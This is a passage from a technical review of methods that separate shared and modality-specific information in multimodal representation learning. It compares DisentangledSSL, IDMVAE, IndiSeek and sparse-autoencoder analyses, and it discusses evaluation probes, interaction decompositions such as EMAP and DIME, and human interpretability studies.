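If Q's private code also held an occupation, that occupation could conflict with the one in P's shared code. The new portrait can show only one of them, so at least one of the codes recovered from it would be wrong.

Zhang and colleagues tested the model on sets of five images that show the same handwritten digit over different backgrounds. The digit sits in a random quadrant of each image, so digit is a shared factor and quadrant is a private one. They trained linear probes on each code to predict both factors:

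| Model | Digit from shared code | Quadrant from shared code | Quadrant from private code | Digit from private code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 10% | 25% | 25% | 10% |
| DMVAE | 15.7% | 25.4% | 71.0% | 17.9% |
| MMVAE+ | 38.2% | 35.5% | 99.9% | 34.1% |
| IDMVAE | 98.3% | 27.1% | 99.9% | 16.2% |
| IDMVAE without CrossMI | 11.1% | 26.7% | 99.9% | 35.6% |
| IDMVAE without GenAug | 97.7% | 27.7% | 99.9% | 20.2% |

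DMVAE's shared code hardly predicts the digit and predicts the quadrant no better than guessing, so it seems free of leakage mainly because it contains almost no information. The contrastive term accounts for most of IDMVAE's improvement, and the swapping term removes a little more of the digit information from the private code.

The results are more mixed on bird photographs with captions, where both the photograph and the caption convey the bird's category but only the photograph shows which way it faces. In Zhang and colleagues' ablation, a probe on the shared code predicted direction 59.2% of the time with the swapping term and 49.8% without it (guessing gives 50%). This contradicts their claim that the term removes direction from the shared code. The term did reduce leakage of category into the private code, where probe accuracy fell from 39.5% to 32.2% (guessing gives 12.5%).

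IDMVAE also infers the shared and private codes separately, which *Hölder++* (2026) identifies as a common flaw. In the true distribution, the two codes generally depend on each other once the input is known, even if the factors were independent beforehand. A grey patch in a portrait may be a white coat in dim light or a grey jacket in bright light, so identifying the garment also tells you about the light. *Hölder++* therefore infers the shared code first, then each private code from the input and the shared code.

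### DisentangledSSL and its two objectives

Wang and colleagues do without decoders during training. Their method, DisentangledSSL, turns the definitions of the shared and specific parts into two objectives and optimises them one after the other. For the portrait $X_1$, step 1 learns the shared part:

$$\hat Z_c^1=\arg\max_{Z}\; I(Z;X_2)-\beta\, I(Z;X_1|X_2)$$

The first term rewards information about the biography. The second charges for information about the portrait that the biography does not supply. The biography gets its own shared part, $\hat Z_c^2$, from the same objective with the modalities exchanged. Step 2 then learns the specific part:

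$$\hat Z_s^1=\arg\max_{Z}\; I(Z,\hat Z_c^2;X_1)-\lambda\, I(Z;\hat Z_c^1)$$

Here the first term rewards coverage, meaning that the portrait's specific part and the biography's shared part should together determine the portrait. The biography's shared part comes from the text alone and cannot supply the lighting, so the specific part has to supply it. The second term penalises overlap between the specific part and the portrait's own shared part.

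The order matters because step 1 does not involve the specific part. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that training the two parts together brings no benefit, since a half-trained specific part does not help the model find a better shared one. Joint training might even do harm, because the model can reduce the overlap between the parts by deleting information from the shared part instead of the specific one.

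#### What the weights do in the noisy-bit example

In the earlier example, the portrait shows occupation $A$ and lighting $B$, and the biography gets the occupation wrong one time in ten. Keeping $A$ as the shared part gives 0.531 bits about the biography but also 0.469 surplus bits about the portrait. It therefore scores $0.531-0.469\beta$ in step 1, while keeping nothing scores 0.

| $\beta$ | Keep $A$ | Keep nothing | Better of the two |
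|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.297 | 0 | Keep $A$ |
| 1 | 0.062 | 0 | Keep $A$ |
| 2 | −0.407 | 0 | Keep nothing |

Between just these two choices, keeping $A$ wins only when $\beta$ is below about 1.13.

The same example shows what $\lambda$ does. Suppose step 1 has kept the occupation in both modalities. A specific part that holds only the lighting scores $1+0.531=1.531$, because the biography's noisy copy supplies some of the occupation. A specific part that holds both lighting and occupation determines the portrait, which adds 2 bits, but it shares 1 bit with the shared part, so it scores $2-\lambda$. The lighting-only part scores higher when $\lambda$ exceeds 0.469. With a smaller $\lambda$, the objective favors leaking the occupation into the specific part.

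Wang and colleagues prove that if the Minimum Necessary Information condition is attainable, any positive $\beta$ yields the ideal shared part. They also prove that if the condition is not attainable and the trade-off curve is strictly concave, raising $\beta$ removes useful information as well as surplus information.

#### What the computer actually optimises

Neural networks cannot compute these quantities exactly, so the trained version uses substitutes. Step 1 minimises a contrastive loss minus $\beta$ times the average dot product of matching portrait and biography vectors, so a higher $\beta$ pulls matching vectors closer together. Step 2 applies a contrastive loss to two randomly altered copies of each portrait and replaces the overlap term with an orthogonality penalty, which has the blind spot described above. The thresholds of 1.13 and 0.469 therefore do not apply to real training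 runs.

In simulations, a low $\beta$ left specific factors in the shared part, and accuracy on every factor fell as $\beta$ rose. At very high values, the shared vectors became nearly identical, because identical vectors maximise the dot product, and DMVAE did better. On real data sets, $\lambda$ had little effect. Changing it from 0 to 0.1 altered the accuracy of the specific part by less than 1.6 points on each of the study's five benchmarks.

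### What DisentangledSSL achieved

Results on two of those benchmarks depend heavily on which part one examines. MUStARD has 690 clips from television shows, labeled for sarcasm, and MOSI has 2,199 YouTube clips, labeled for positive or negative sentiment. The scores are the percentage accuracy of linear probes, with standard deviations over three seeds in parentheses.

| Representation | MUStARD | MOSI |
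|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 56.04 (4.19) | 64.24 (0.88) |
| DisentangledSSL, shared part | 54.11 (1.51) | 65.16 (0.81) |
| DisentangledSSL, specific parts | 61.60 (2.61) | 51.70 (0.72) |
| DisentangledSSL, both | 56.52 (2.18) | 65.11 (0.80) |

In Wang and colleagues' headline comparison, DisentangledSSL reaches 61.60% accuracy on MUStARD against CLIP's 56.04%, and 65.16% on MOSI against CLIP's 64.24%. Each DisentangledSSL figure is the best of three representations, while CLIP has only one. The MUStARD figure comes from the specific parts alone, and adding the shared part lowers accuracy to about CLIP's level. This pattern is perhaps more interesting than the headline comparison, and it makes sense for sarcasm, where tone and words often conflict.

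The evidence for an advantage is weak, though. With three seeds per method, the MUStARD gap is about two standard errors and the MOSI gap about 1.3. These standard errors reflect only the randomness of training. The choice of test clips would add a sampling error of nearly two points even if all 690 MUStARD clips were in the test set, and the real test set is smaller.

The drug-screening results are more consistent. Given the response of cells to an unknown drug, DisentangledSSL ranked the molecules in the test set by how likely they were to have caused it. On images of cells, the right molecule was in the top 30 in 22.82% (0.45) of cases, compared with 20.22% (0.67) for CLIP and 9.01% for random ranking. On gene expression, the figures were 30.84% (0.66) for DisentangledSSL, 29.44% (0.30) for CLIP and 4.52% for random ranking. DisentangledSSL also ranked the right molecule first more often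 than CLIP, in 4.03% of cases compared with 3.30% on images, and 4.48% compared with 3.95% on gene expression. Another method, JointOpt, did so in 4.67% of cases on gene expression, more than either.

JointOpt trains all the parts together, so Wang and colleagues use it to show the advantage of training in sequence. But JointOpt also lacks the $\beta$ compression term. With $\beta=0$, DisentangledSSL's top-30 rate on cell images fell to 20.20%, slightly below JointOpt's 20.71%. The retrieval gain therefore seems to come from the compression term, not the order of training.

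These experiments measure accuracy, retrieval and redundancy. They did not test whether people understood the model better or whether its decisions became fairer.

### Better estimates, frozen encoders and more modalities

Several newer methods keep the idea of separate information objectives but change how to compute them or where to apply them. One problem is that a contrastive loss gives a lower bound on mutual information. That suits a quantity one wants to raise, but Wen and colleagues point out that pushing a lower bound down does not guarantee that the true value falls. To remove leakage, one needs an upper bound, such as the contrastive log-ratio upper bound (CLUB):

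$$I_{CLUB}(X;Y)=\mathbb E_{\text{true pairs}}\big[\log p(y|x)\big]-\mathbb E_{\text{random pairs}}\big[\log p(y|x)\big]$$

The random pairs match each $x$ with an independently drawn $y$. For occupation and its noisy copy, the average is −0.469 bits over the real pairs and −1.737 bits over the random pairs, so the bound is 1.268 bits, while the true mutual information is 0.531 bits. The bound is loose, but reducing it to zero would also reduce the mutual information to zero.

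Gui, Ma and Ma (2025), in *IndiSeek learns information-guided disentangled representations*, combine this bound with reconstruction. They first train shared parts $C_1$ and $C_2$ as CLIP does, and then choose the portrait's specific part $Z_1$ to minimise

$$I_{CLUB}(Z_1;C_2)+\frac{\lambda}{2\,\mathbb E\lVert X_1\rVert^2}\,\min_g\,\mathbb E\lVert g(Z_1,C_1)-X_1\rVert^2$$

Here $\lambda$ rewards coverage, unlike in DisentangledSSL. The overlap term uses the biography's shared part because $C_1$ may have captured some information about lighting by mistake. If it has, making $Z_1$ independent of $C_1$ would remove that information from the specific part, where it belongs. Gui and colleagues estimate the density $p$ with normal distributions, so the bound is only as reliable as that fit.

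One test of IndiSeek used six simulated variables, one of which was the product of two others and so uncorrelated with both. Given the shared features, an ideal specific part would depend only on the two variables unrelated to them. DisentangledSSL's specific part also depended clearly on the other variables, while IndiSeek's depended on them much less. IndiSeek scored 70.03% on MOSI over ten seeds (standard error 1.39), compared with 67.61% for CLIP (standard error 0.66). Each score is for the best of seven settings of $\lambda$, which favours methods that have such a setting to tune.

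Training encoders from scratch requires many paired examples. *MultiLoReFT* (Tonekaboni, Schuster and Uhler, 2026) instead freezes pretrained encoders and learns small projections of their outputs, so it works on an existing model's vectors, as sparse autoencoders do. Its loss has three terms. An HSIC term with a Gaussian kernel penalises dependence between the parts, an orthogonality term keeps the shared and specific projections from using the same directions, and a contrastive term preserves information from the original vectors. During training, the method also prunes directions that carry little weight, so users don't have to set the size of each part in advance.

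They tested it on CREMA-D, a set of video and audio recordings of actors speaking fixed sentences. Logistic-regression probes gave these accuracies, in per cent:

| Part | Sentence | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 68.5 | 50.1 | 90.1 |
| Video-specific | 24.5 | 85.7 | 69.6 |
| Audio-specific | 99.2 | 50.6 | 66.9 |

Each attribute is easiest to predict from the part where one would expect it, and the gaps are larger than for the two rival methods in the study. However, the shared part still contains much information about the sentence, and both specific parts contain some information about sex, so deleting the shared part would not fully hide an actor's sex. The race result also varied a lot between runs, with a spread of 13.2 points for the video-specific part. Another limitation is that a projection cannot recover information that a frozen encoder has discarded.

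The number of possible parts grows quickly with the number of modalities, because each group of modalities may share something that the rest lack. Ten modalities have 1,023 such groups. *RePercENT* (Rizou, Frossard and Thanou, 2026) compares modalities only in pairs. For each modality, it keeps one part for what it shares with each other modality and one for what that other modality lacks, which makes 180 parts for ten modalities. A single module per modality produces all of that modality's parts. Information that arises only from three modalities together has no part of its own.

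*RePercENT* optimises all the parts jointly, contrary to Wang and colleagues' advice. Rizou and colleagues prove that when the Minimum Necessary Information condition is attainable and the weight on the shared terms is at least $\lambda$, every solution of the ideal sequential problem also solves the joint one. When the condition is not attainable, the joint optimum falls short of the ideal score by at most $2(1+\lambda)\delta_c$, where $\delta_c$ is the tolerance in Wang and colleagues' definition. The theorems do not guarantee that training finds these optimal solutions. In tests with text and video, *RePercENT* scored 62.59% on MOSI, below the 65.35% that Rizou and colleagues measured for DisentangledSSL, but it outperformed DisentangledSSL on two other data sets and used less than half as many parameters.

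### Testing whether the factors came apart

#### Probes in both directions

The basic check is to train probes to predict every labeled factor from each part of the representation. In the salary example, probes would predict occupation and lighting from both the shared part and the portrait-specific part, giving four scores. High scores for occupation from the shared part and lighting from the portrait-specific part show coverage. The other two scores measure leakage and should be close to chance. Low leakage means little without coverage, because a nearly empty code like DMVAE's shared code also leaks little.

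Linear probes are not enough to test for separation, because they can miss information that a nonlinear classifier would find. In the career-stage example, a linear classifier that uses $s$ to identify mid-career applicants is right two times in three, no better than always answering "not mid-career". A classifier that can combine two thresholds is always right. Zhang and colleagues' experiments contain a real case of this, though they do not present it as one. They generated digit images from a random shared code and a private code taken from a real image. If the private code contained nothing about the digit, the new image would show the real image's digit about 10% of the time.

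| Model | Linear probe finds the digit in the private code | Decoder reproduces the digit from the private code |
|---|---|---|
| DMVAE | 17.9% | 53.2% |
| MMVAE+ | 34.1% | 91.5% |
| IDMVAE | 16.2% | 16.2% |

The decoder is a nonlinear network trained to decode these codes, and for MMVAE+ it recovers the digit almost every time. Using only the linear probe would have badly underestimated how much digit information leaked into the codes.

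A nonlinear probe can also fail for lack of data or training, so it is sensible to check that the same probe can find the factor in a part known to contain it. A successful probe does not always reveal a fault in the model, because correlated factors predict one another. The shuffling test that Daunhawer and colleagues used can distinguish these cases, but it requires control over how the data are generated.

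#### Reconstruction gain

Without labels, an assessor can still check whether the two parts duplicate each other. Wang and colleagues train small decoders to rebuild the input from the shared part, from the specific part and from both, and measure how much the combination improves $R^2$. If each part alone rebuilds the input almost as well as both together, they are largely redundant. On the cell-image data set, the gain for molecules was 0.153 for DisentangledSSL, 0.130 for JointOpt and 0.123 for DMVAE. The ranking was different on MOSEI, a larger collection of opinion videos, where Rizou and colleagues measured a gain for text of 0.015 for DisentangledSSL, 0.060 for JointOpt and 0.076 for *RePercENT*.

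The gain can be high even when the parts don't hold the right factors. Suppose a portrait consists of two independent standard normal factors, age and lighting. If one part holds age and the other holds lighting, each part explains half the variance and together they explain all of it, so the gain is 0.5. If the two factors are rotated by 45 degrees, each part holds an equal mixture of age and lighting and has no clear meaning. Each part still explains half the variance, so the gain is still 0.5.

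#### Scores that need the true factors

Simulated data allow stricter scores because the true factors are known. DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. To compute it, one trains a predictor for each factor and records how much it relies on each entry of the representation. Let $p_k$ be the share of an entry's total importance that belongs to factor $k$, out of $K$ factors. The entry's disentanglement is

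$$1+\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\log_K p_k$$

which is 1 if the entry serves a single factor and 0 if it serves all of them equally. Completeness applies the same formula to each factor's importance across entries, and informativeness is how well the predictors do.

The mutual information gap looks at each factor $v_k$ and subtracts the information in the second most informative entry from that in the most informative one:

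$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{I(z_{(1)};v_k)-I(z_{(2)};v_k)}{H(v_k)}$$

The scores can disagree. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are independent fair coin flips and the representation is $(A,A,B)$. Each entry encodes only one factor, so disentanglement is 1. But two entries are equally informative about $A$, so the gap for $A$ is 0 and the average gap over both factors is 0.5. Completeness for $A$ is about 0.37 if the predictor relies equally on both copies.

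For shared and specific parts, it makes more sense to score each part as a whole than entry by entry. An entry-by-entry score would penalise a model for mixing age and height within the shared part, even though the identifiability theorem for paired data allows this mixing.

#### Repeated seeds and reruns

Locatello and colleagues found that the random seed could matter more than the method, so a single successful run is weak evidence that a method works. Researchers should report the spread with every score and name the measure they used, because standard errors are smaller than standard deviations for the same data. Wang and colleagues give standard deviations, while Gui and colleagues give standard errors.

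Other groups have also rerun DisentangledSSL. Gui and colleagues trained it with ten seeds, using a smaller network and no data augmentation. With both parts together, it scored 56.16% on MUStARD against 55.36% for CLIP, and 67.52% against 67.61% on MOSI. In Rizou and colleagues' rerun, it reached 74.33% on MOSEI, three points below the original result. Differences in set-up may explain much of the gap between the reruns and the original results, but such gaps are as large as many of the improvements that papers in this field report.

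#### Common faults

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No leakage, but the shared part predicts almost nothing | The shared part is nearly empty because the shared factor barely affects reconstruction | Add a contrastive term between the modalities' shared codes |
| Nearly identical shared vectors for all inputs | Collapse under a very high $\beta$ | Lower $\beta$ and monitor the spread of the vectors |
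| Shared factors in the specific part | The decoder takes a shortcut through the private code, or the overlap penalty is too weak | Draw private codes at random when reconstructing across modalities, or strengthen the penalty |
| Specific factors in the shared part | $\beta$ is too low, or the shared part has spare dimensions | Raise $\beta$ or prune dimensions, then check coverage again |
| A linear probe fails but a nonlinear one succeeds | An orthogonality penalty removed only correlations | Use HSIC with a Gaussian kernel or an upper bound on mutual information |
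| Leakage disappears when the factors are shuffled | The factors are correlated in the data | Collect or simulate data in which they vary independently; a stronger penalty may delete useful information |
| High reconstruction gain, but probes find every factor in both parts | The parts hold different mixtures of the same factors | Train on pairs that share only the intended factors, or use some labels |
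| The ranking of methods changes between runs | Too few seeds or too small a test set | Run more seeds, report the spread and choose settings on separate validation data |

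## Explaining predictions with the separated parts

### Comparing predictions from each part

Once a representation has passed these tests, the simplest way to explain predictions with it is to train separate predictors on the shared part, each specific part and all the parts together, then compare their accuracy. For example, DisentangledSSL's specific parts predicted sarcasm better than its shared part did, which suggests that much of the evidence for sarcasm is not shared between modalities.

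Such a comparison shows what a certain type of predictor can extract from the data, but it doesn't explain any single prediction. Suppose the shared part yields the right salary band for 70 applicants out of 100, and adding the portrait-specific part raises this to 72. The portrait may have corrected two predictions and changed nothing else, or corrected 15 and made 13 correct ones wrong. The accuracies are the same either way, so an applicant can't learn from them whether the portrait affected their own result.

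A part can also matter even if accuracy stays the same without it. If information about occupation has leaked into the portrait-specific part, a new predictor trained without the shared part can be just as accurate, although the predictor trained on everything may have used the shared part. A part that looks useless alone may also be decisive in combination with another, as in the earlier example, where both coin flips are needed to tell whether they differ.

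Synergy is information that only the combination of modalities provides. The thesis *Foundations of Multisensory Artificial Intelligence* (2024) derives bounds on synergy from labelled examples of each modality and unlabelled pairs, then uses them to bound how well a multimodal model could perform. This helps a team decide which modality is worth collecting.

Each accuracy also comes from a newly trained predictor, so the comparison may reveal little about the model people use. Hessel and Lee (2020) point out in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?* that the differences are often small and can come from random seeds or the search for good settings. They propose analysing one trained model instead.

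### Splitting a trained model's output

Empirical multimodally-additive projection (EMAP) approximates a model's outputs as closely as possible using only the sum of a text score and an image score. Whatever this sum cannot reproduce is an interaction, where the effect of one modality depends on the other.

Here are an invented salary model's predictions for every combination of two biographies and two portraits. Salaries are in thousands of dollars, with the additive approximation in parentheses.

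| | Portrait P | Portrait Q | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short career | 60 (65) | 50 (45) | 55 |
| Long career | 100 (95) | 70 (75) | 85 |
| Column mean | 80 | 60 | 70 |

Write $f_{ij}$ for the salary with biography $i$ and portrait $j$. We want text scores $\tau_i$ and image scores $\phi_j$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i,j}(f_{ij}-\tau_i-\phi_j)^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\tau_i$ to zero gives $\tau_i+\bar\phi=\bar f_{i\cdot}$, where the right-hand side is the row mean and $\bar\phi$ is the average image score. Doing the same for $\phi_j$ gives $\phi_j+\bar\tau=\bar f_{\cdot j}$, the column mean. Averaging either equation over its index shows that $\bar\tau+\bar\phi$ is the overall mean $\bar f$. Adding the two equations then yields

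$$\tau_i+\phi_j=\bar f_{i\cdot}+\bar f_{\cdot j}-\bar f$$

For the long career with portrait P, the additive version gives $85+80-70=95$. The model's recommendation is 100, so the interaction is 5. Replacing portrait Q with portrait P raises the additive result by 20 with either biography, but it raises the model's recommendation by 10 with the short career and by 30 with the long one.

With $N$ real pairs, EMAP runs the model on all $N^2$ combinations, including biographies paired with other people's portraits. For a classifier, it works on the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. The assessor then measures the accuracy of the additive version on the real pairs. If that accuracy is lower than the original model's, the interactions were helping.

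Hessel and Lee first checked the method on tasks that should need interactions. One was a simulated task whose answer depends on the dot product of two vectors. The others were VQA 2.0 and GQA, two sets of questions about photographs, balanced so that neither the question nor the image alone would be enough to answer them. Hessel and Lee then tested the method on seven tasks without such balancing, two of which are in the last rows of the table. All figures are percentages.

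| Task | Model | Additive version | Guessing or a constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated dot product | 99.0 | 53.8 | 50 |
| VQA 2.0 | 70.3 | 40.5 | 23.4 |
| GQA | 60.3 | 41.0 | 18.1 |
| How a tweet's text and image relate (F1 score) | 53.4 | 51.0 | 17.2 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 80.9 | 80.7 | 66.2 |

On tweet sentiment, the better model scored 80.9%, while a linear model, which can only add the modalities' contributions, scored 76.1%. The better model's additive version kept almost all of this gain, so that gain must have come from better use of each modality separately. Comparing only the two models' scores could wrongly suggest that it came from interactions. On six of the seven unbalanced tasks, the additive version did about as well as the full model.

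These results apply to particular models and data, and don't show that the tasks need no interaction, since a better model might find interactions that these models missed. Hessel and Lee sampled more than five million random logical functions of three yes-or-no features in each modality, and an additive model could not reproduce any of them exactly.

EMAP's split also differs from the split into shared and specific information. A model might add \$20,000 to its prediction for a white coat in the portrait and another \$20,000 for the word "doctor" in the biography. Both contributions are single-modality by EMAP's definition, even though the two modalities convey the same fact.

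The mismatched pairs are a practical concern because the averages include the model's responses to them, even though a pair such as a grey-haired face and a recent graduate's biography may be unlike anything in the training data. Chen and colleagues' salary test includes every such combination, so an assessor could compute the additive version from their outputs without running the model again.

### From whole data sets to single predictions

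Hessel and Lee say that EMAP can identify individual cases in which interactions change the model's answer, but they warn against drawing conclusions from single cases. Lyu, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *DIME*, go further and explain which pieces of an input are behind each contribution. In the notation of the salary table, they split each output into

$$f_{ij}=\tau_i+\phi_j+\gamma_{ij}$$

and require the interaction $\gamma_{ij}$ to average zero over every row and every column. This makes $\tau_i+\phi_j$ the additive projection and $\gamma_{ij}$ the remainder. They then apply LIME, a standard method that alters random pieces of an input many times and fits a linear model to the resulting changes in output. A piece with a large positive weight supports the prediction. Applying LIME to the additive part and to the interaction, for the image and for the text, gives four explanations of each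 prediction.

For the applicant with the long career and portrait P, the model recommends a salary of \$100,000, of which \$95,000 comes from the additive part and \$5,000 from the interaction. Suppose that covering the jacket in the portrait lowers the model's output from \$60,000 to \$58,000 with the short career and from \$100,000 to \$84,000 with the long one. Recomputing the means gives this applicant an additive part of \$82,500 and an interaction of \$1,500. The additive part therefore accounts for \$12,500 of the \$16,000 drop, and the interaction for \$3,500.

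Altering one portrait changes only one column of the $N\times N$ table, so Lyu and colleagues store the rest and recompute only that column. With 100 sampled pairs and 1,000 alterations, this takes 100,000 runs of the model after the 10,000 that fill the table, whereas recomputing the whole table for every alteration would take 10 million.

In one example, the question is what a table is made of and the model answers "glass". The additive explanation for the image highlights a glass bottle and a wine glass as well as the table, while the interaction explanation highlights only the table.

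On simulated data with known contributions, DIME's weights had correlations of 0.95 to 0.98 with the true ones, while ordinary LIME mixed additive and interaction contributions and reached only 0.63 to 0.70 with each. On real images, replacing the question barely changed the additive explanation for the image but clearly changed the interaction explanation. The image score $\phi_j$ doesn't depend on the question by definition, so the stability of the additive explanation mainly confirms that averaging over a sample works well enough.

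In the human evaluation, five people with some background in machine learning looked at the same 52 predictions on VQA 2.0. They judged whether each prediction came mainly from the text alone, the image alone, the interaction, or both single-modality contributions and the interaction. They did this first with ordinary LIME explanations and then with DIME's. Their average confidence rose from 2.23 to 3.77 out of 5. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level), rose from 0.18 to 0.57.

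Agreement increased substantially, but the study did not score the judgments against a correct answer. DIME's display is also already sorted into the categories participants had to choose between, so they could agree by reading off the largest weights. And everyone saw LIME first, so some of the added confidence may have come from seeing each case a second time.

In a separate exercise, annotators found enough evidence in DIME's explanations to categorise 118 of 140 predictions by whether the model had located the relevant part of the image. In eight of the 118, the model had picked out a wrong object that shared the property in question, such as a white cat when the question was about a dog's white paws. An accuracy score would not reveal this error. However, DIME needs continuous scores, and it often failed on a model that outputs only a single answer. Adding a third modality would increase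 the number of model runs from $N^2$ to $N^3$.

### Decomposing a model's vectors with a sparse autoencoder

EMAP and DIME treat the model as a closed box. A sparse autoencoder works on the vectors inside it and tries to rewrite each one as a sum of a few recognisable concepts. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a common version:

$$z=\text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(W_{enc}(h-b))\big),\qquad \hat h=W_{dec}\,z+b$$

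Here $h$ is a vector from the frozen model. The encoder matrix $W_{enc}$ computes a score for every feature in a large set, ReLU replaces negative scores with zero, and TopK keeps only the $K$ largest. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is one feature's direction, so $\hat h$ is a weighted sum of at most $K$ directions plus a constant vector $b$. Training adjusts the matrices and $b$ to minimise $\lVert\hat h-h\rVert^2$. People then name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

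The autoencoder separates concepts from one another, but it does not separate shared from modality-specific information, because its loss rewards only accurate reconstruction from few features. It might learn one "doctor" feature that responds to both white coats and the word "surgeon", or separate features for images and text. Occupation is shared information in both cases, so a feature that responds only to images does not necessarily hold image-specific information.

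#### Which features respond to one modality

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, measured this with a modality score. For feature $i$, it is the average activation on images divided by the sum of the averages on images and on text:

$$\frac{\mathbb E_{image}[z_i]}{\mathbb E_{image}[z_i]+\mathbb E_{text}[z_i]}$$

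In autoencoders trained on each of four vision-language models, including CLIP, most features scored close to 0 or 1, and these single-modality features accounted for almost all of the total activation.

The TopK selection step is part of the reason some features are active for only one modality. Many features point in directions that barely distinguish images from text. But if one modality gives slightly higher scores along such a direction, TopK may keep the feature for that modality and drop it for the other. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that single-modality features still form pairs across modalities. The features in a pair are active on matching inputs and point in similar directions. For example, an image feature for surfboards pairs with a cluster of text features for related descriptions.

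Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, found another reason. They trained separate autoencoders on images and text and looked up the features for 65 kinds of object. The image and text directions for the same object had an average cosine distance of 0.511, or an angle of about 61 degrees.

Suppose two directions have a cosine of 0.5. The best single direction to represent both lies halfway between them, 30 degrees from each, and loses $(1-0.5)/2$, or 25%, of each vector's squared length. An autoencoder with enough features avoids this error by keeping the two directions separate. Adding a training loss that forces them together makes reconstruction worse, as Lee and colleagues prove for a simple case. They instead train two separate autoencoders and then match their features by how often they are active together. On CLIP vectors, this ranked a correct caption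 first for 16.0% of images, compared with 6.1% for one autoencoder trained on both modalities. An autoencoder with one of the alignment losses reached 7.1%, though it classified images slightly better (26.6% against 25.1%).

Whether features respond to one modality or both depends on the method as well as the model. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) reports that standard autoencoders give mostly single-modality features, while a version based on matching pursuit finds features that respond to both images and text. Matching pursuit selects features one at a time and subtracts each before choosing the next.

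It may also depend on where the vectors come from. CLIP encodes images and text separately, but in models such as LLaVA the image and the words pass through the same language model. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) compared the most active 1% of features for images and text of the same class in LLaVA 1.5 and found overlap for most of the classes examined, though this result is qualitative and preliminary. *Line of Sight* (2025) mentions that in Anthropic's model Claude, autoencoders trained only on text found features that also represent images, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

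The difference matters when removing a concept to reduce bias, as methods like DebiasLens try to do, because switching off an image feature for gender could leave a separate text feature for gender fully active.

#### How far to trust a feature

Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five autoencoders, each with 4,096 features, on the same vectors with different random seeds. When they matched the features between runs as well as possible, the average similarity was only 0.16, where 1 would mean identical directions. The average was 0.92 for the 512 most active features in each run, which carried about 99% of the activation. The less stable features included some for coherent but rare concepts, such as yaks. An assessor looking for something uncommon, such as a particular kind of religious dress, might therefore find a feature for it in one run but not in the next.

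Even a stable, correctly named feature may have no effect on the prediction. One can test this by changing the feature and observing the output. Lee and colleagues did this for image search by adding a concept's direction, such as the one for elephants, to an image's vector. The search returned images with that concept more successfully than when it used features from competing methods. Altering the input itself also tests dependence, but has its own requirements.

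### What people understood

Few studies test whether people understand separated representations, and the most informative one uses a single modality. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (2021), Ross, Chen and colleagues gave each participant an image, a target image and a control for each entry of the representation. Participants tried to make the image match the target by moving the controls, which changed the image immediately. They could skip a question after 30 seconds (45 for handwritten digits).

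Ross and colleagues recruited 15 participants online for each data set of simple shapes or curves and 15 for each representation of the digits. The table gives the average share of questions that participants completed.

| Data | Representation | DCI disentanglement | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Ordinary autoencoder | 0.14 | 15% |
| Shapes | Variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 51% |
| Shapes | True factors | 1.00 | 75% |
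| Curves | Ordinary autoencoder | 0.21 | 34% |
| Curves | Variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 63% |
| Curves | True factors | 1.00 | 83% |
| Digits | Ordinary autoencoder | unknown | 38% |
| Digits | Variational autoencoder | unknown | 40% |
| Digits | With a penalty on dependence between entries | unknown | 62% |
| Digits | With that penalty and digit labels | unknown | 73% |

Participants performed better with more disentangled representations, which is good evidence that separation can help people. The digit results probably understate the differences, because Ross and colleagues excluded participants who solved none of the seven questions, and this removed more people from the hardest representations.

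They also tried a more conventional test, in which participants saw examples and guessed whether a hidden entry was low, medium or high. The test did not reliably distinguish the representations. On the curves, people guessed correctly 81% of the time with the ordinary autoencoder and only 65% with the true factors. Interviews suggested that this happened because participants matched pictures by eye and did not try to work out what the entries meant. A high score on an explanation task is therefore not enough to show understanding.

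Newer studies use different tasks. *InfoDisent* (2024) tested explanations of image classifiers on 60 people per data set, who each answered 20 questions. In one study, participants saw an image with explanations for the model's two most likely classes, and they did significantly better than random guessing. Beating random guessing is a low bar, and the result doesn't show whether other explanations would have worked just as well.

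*Conceptualizing Embeddings* (2026) ran three small studies of concept-based explanations for vision-language models, with 23, 22 and 21 participants. Participants chose between two explanations of an image, selected relevant concepts from a list of six, or rated how well descriptions fitted an image. These tasks can show that concept names suit an image, but participants never had to predict the model's output. *MultiViz* (2022) designed a test in which people must do this from the explanations alone. Some see how important each modality was, others also see the interactions between modalities, and others see both of these and the model's internal features. Comparing these groups can show which kind of explanation helps.

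### Why clean parts may have no names

Participants in Ross and colleagues' study failed to complete a quarter of the questions about shapes, even with the true factors as controls. One reason is that a factor's effect can depend on the other factors. Each curve was the sum of a straight line and a wave, and changing the wave's frequency has almost no visible effect when the wave's height is close to zero. A person who tries the frequency control then may conclude that it does nothing.

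People sometimes understand a component but have no word for it. Ten students thought aloud while working with the digits and could type in labels for the controls. For the version trained with digit labels, they agreed on the control that chose the digit, calling it "number", "digit" or "class". But their labels for another control were "up", "Widthish", "paint white" and "rotate cw, change focus". One participant said of the version without digit labels that "there's not an agreed upon word for it".

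Shared and specific parts can also be hard to interpret. Each entry of a shared part may mix several factors, as the theorem for paired data allows. A portrait-specific part might combine lighting, pose, background and camera quality, and that combination need not have a name.

Separation also does not always help specialists find what they are looking for. In a bachelor's thesis, *Multi-omic Latent Interaction Modelling at Single-Cell Resolution*, Fręchowicz (2026) extended a model of gene expression to include protein measurements. One version divided the description of each cell into shared and modality-specific parts, and another kept a single common description. The divided version reconstructed the two modalities more evenly, but both versions yielded fewer links between genetic variants and model factors than the original model, which used gene expression alone.

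## Building counterfactual inputs and checking that they are valid

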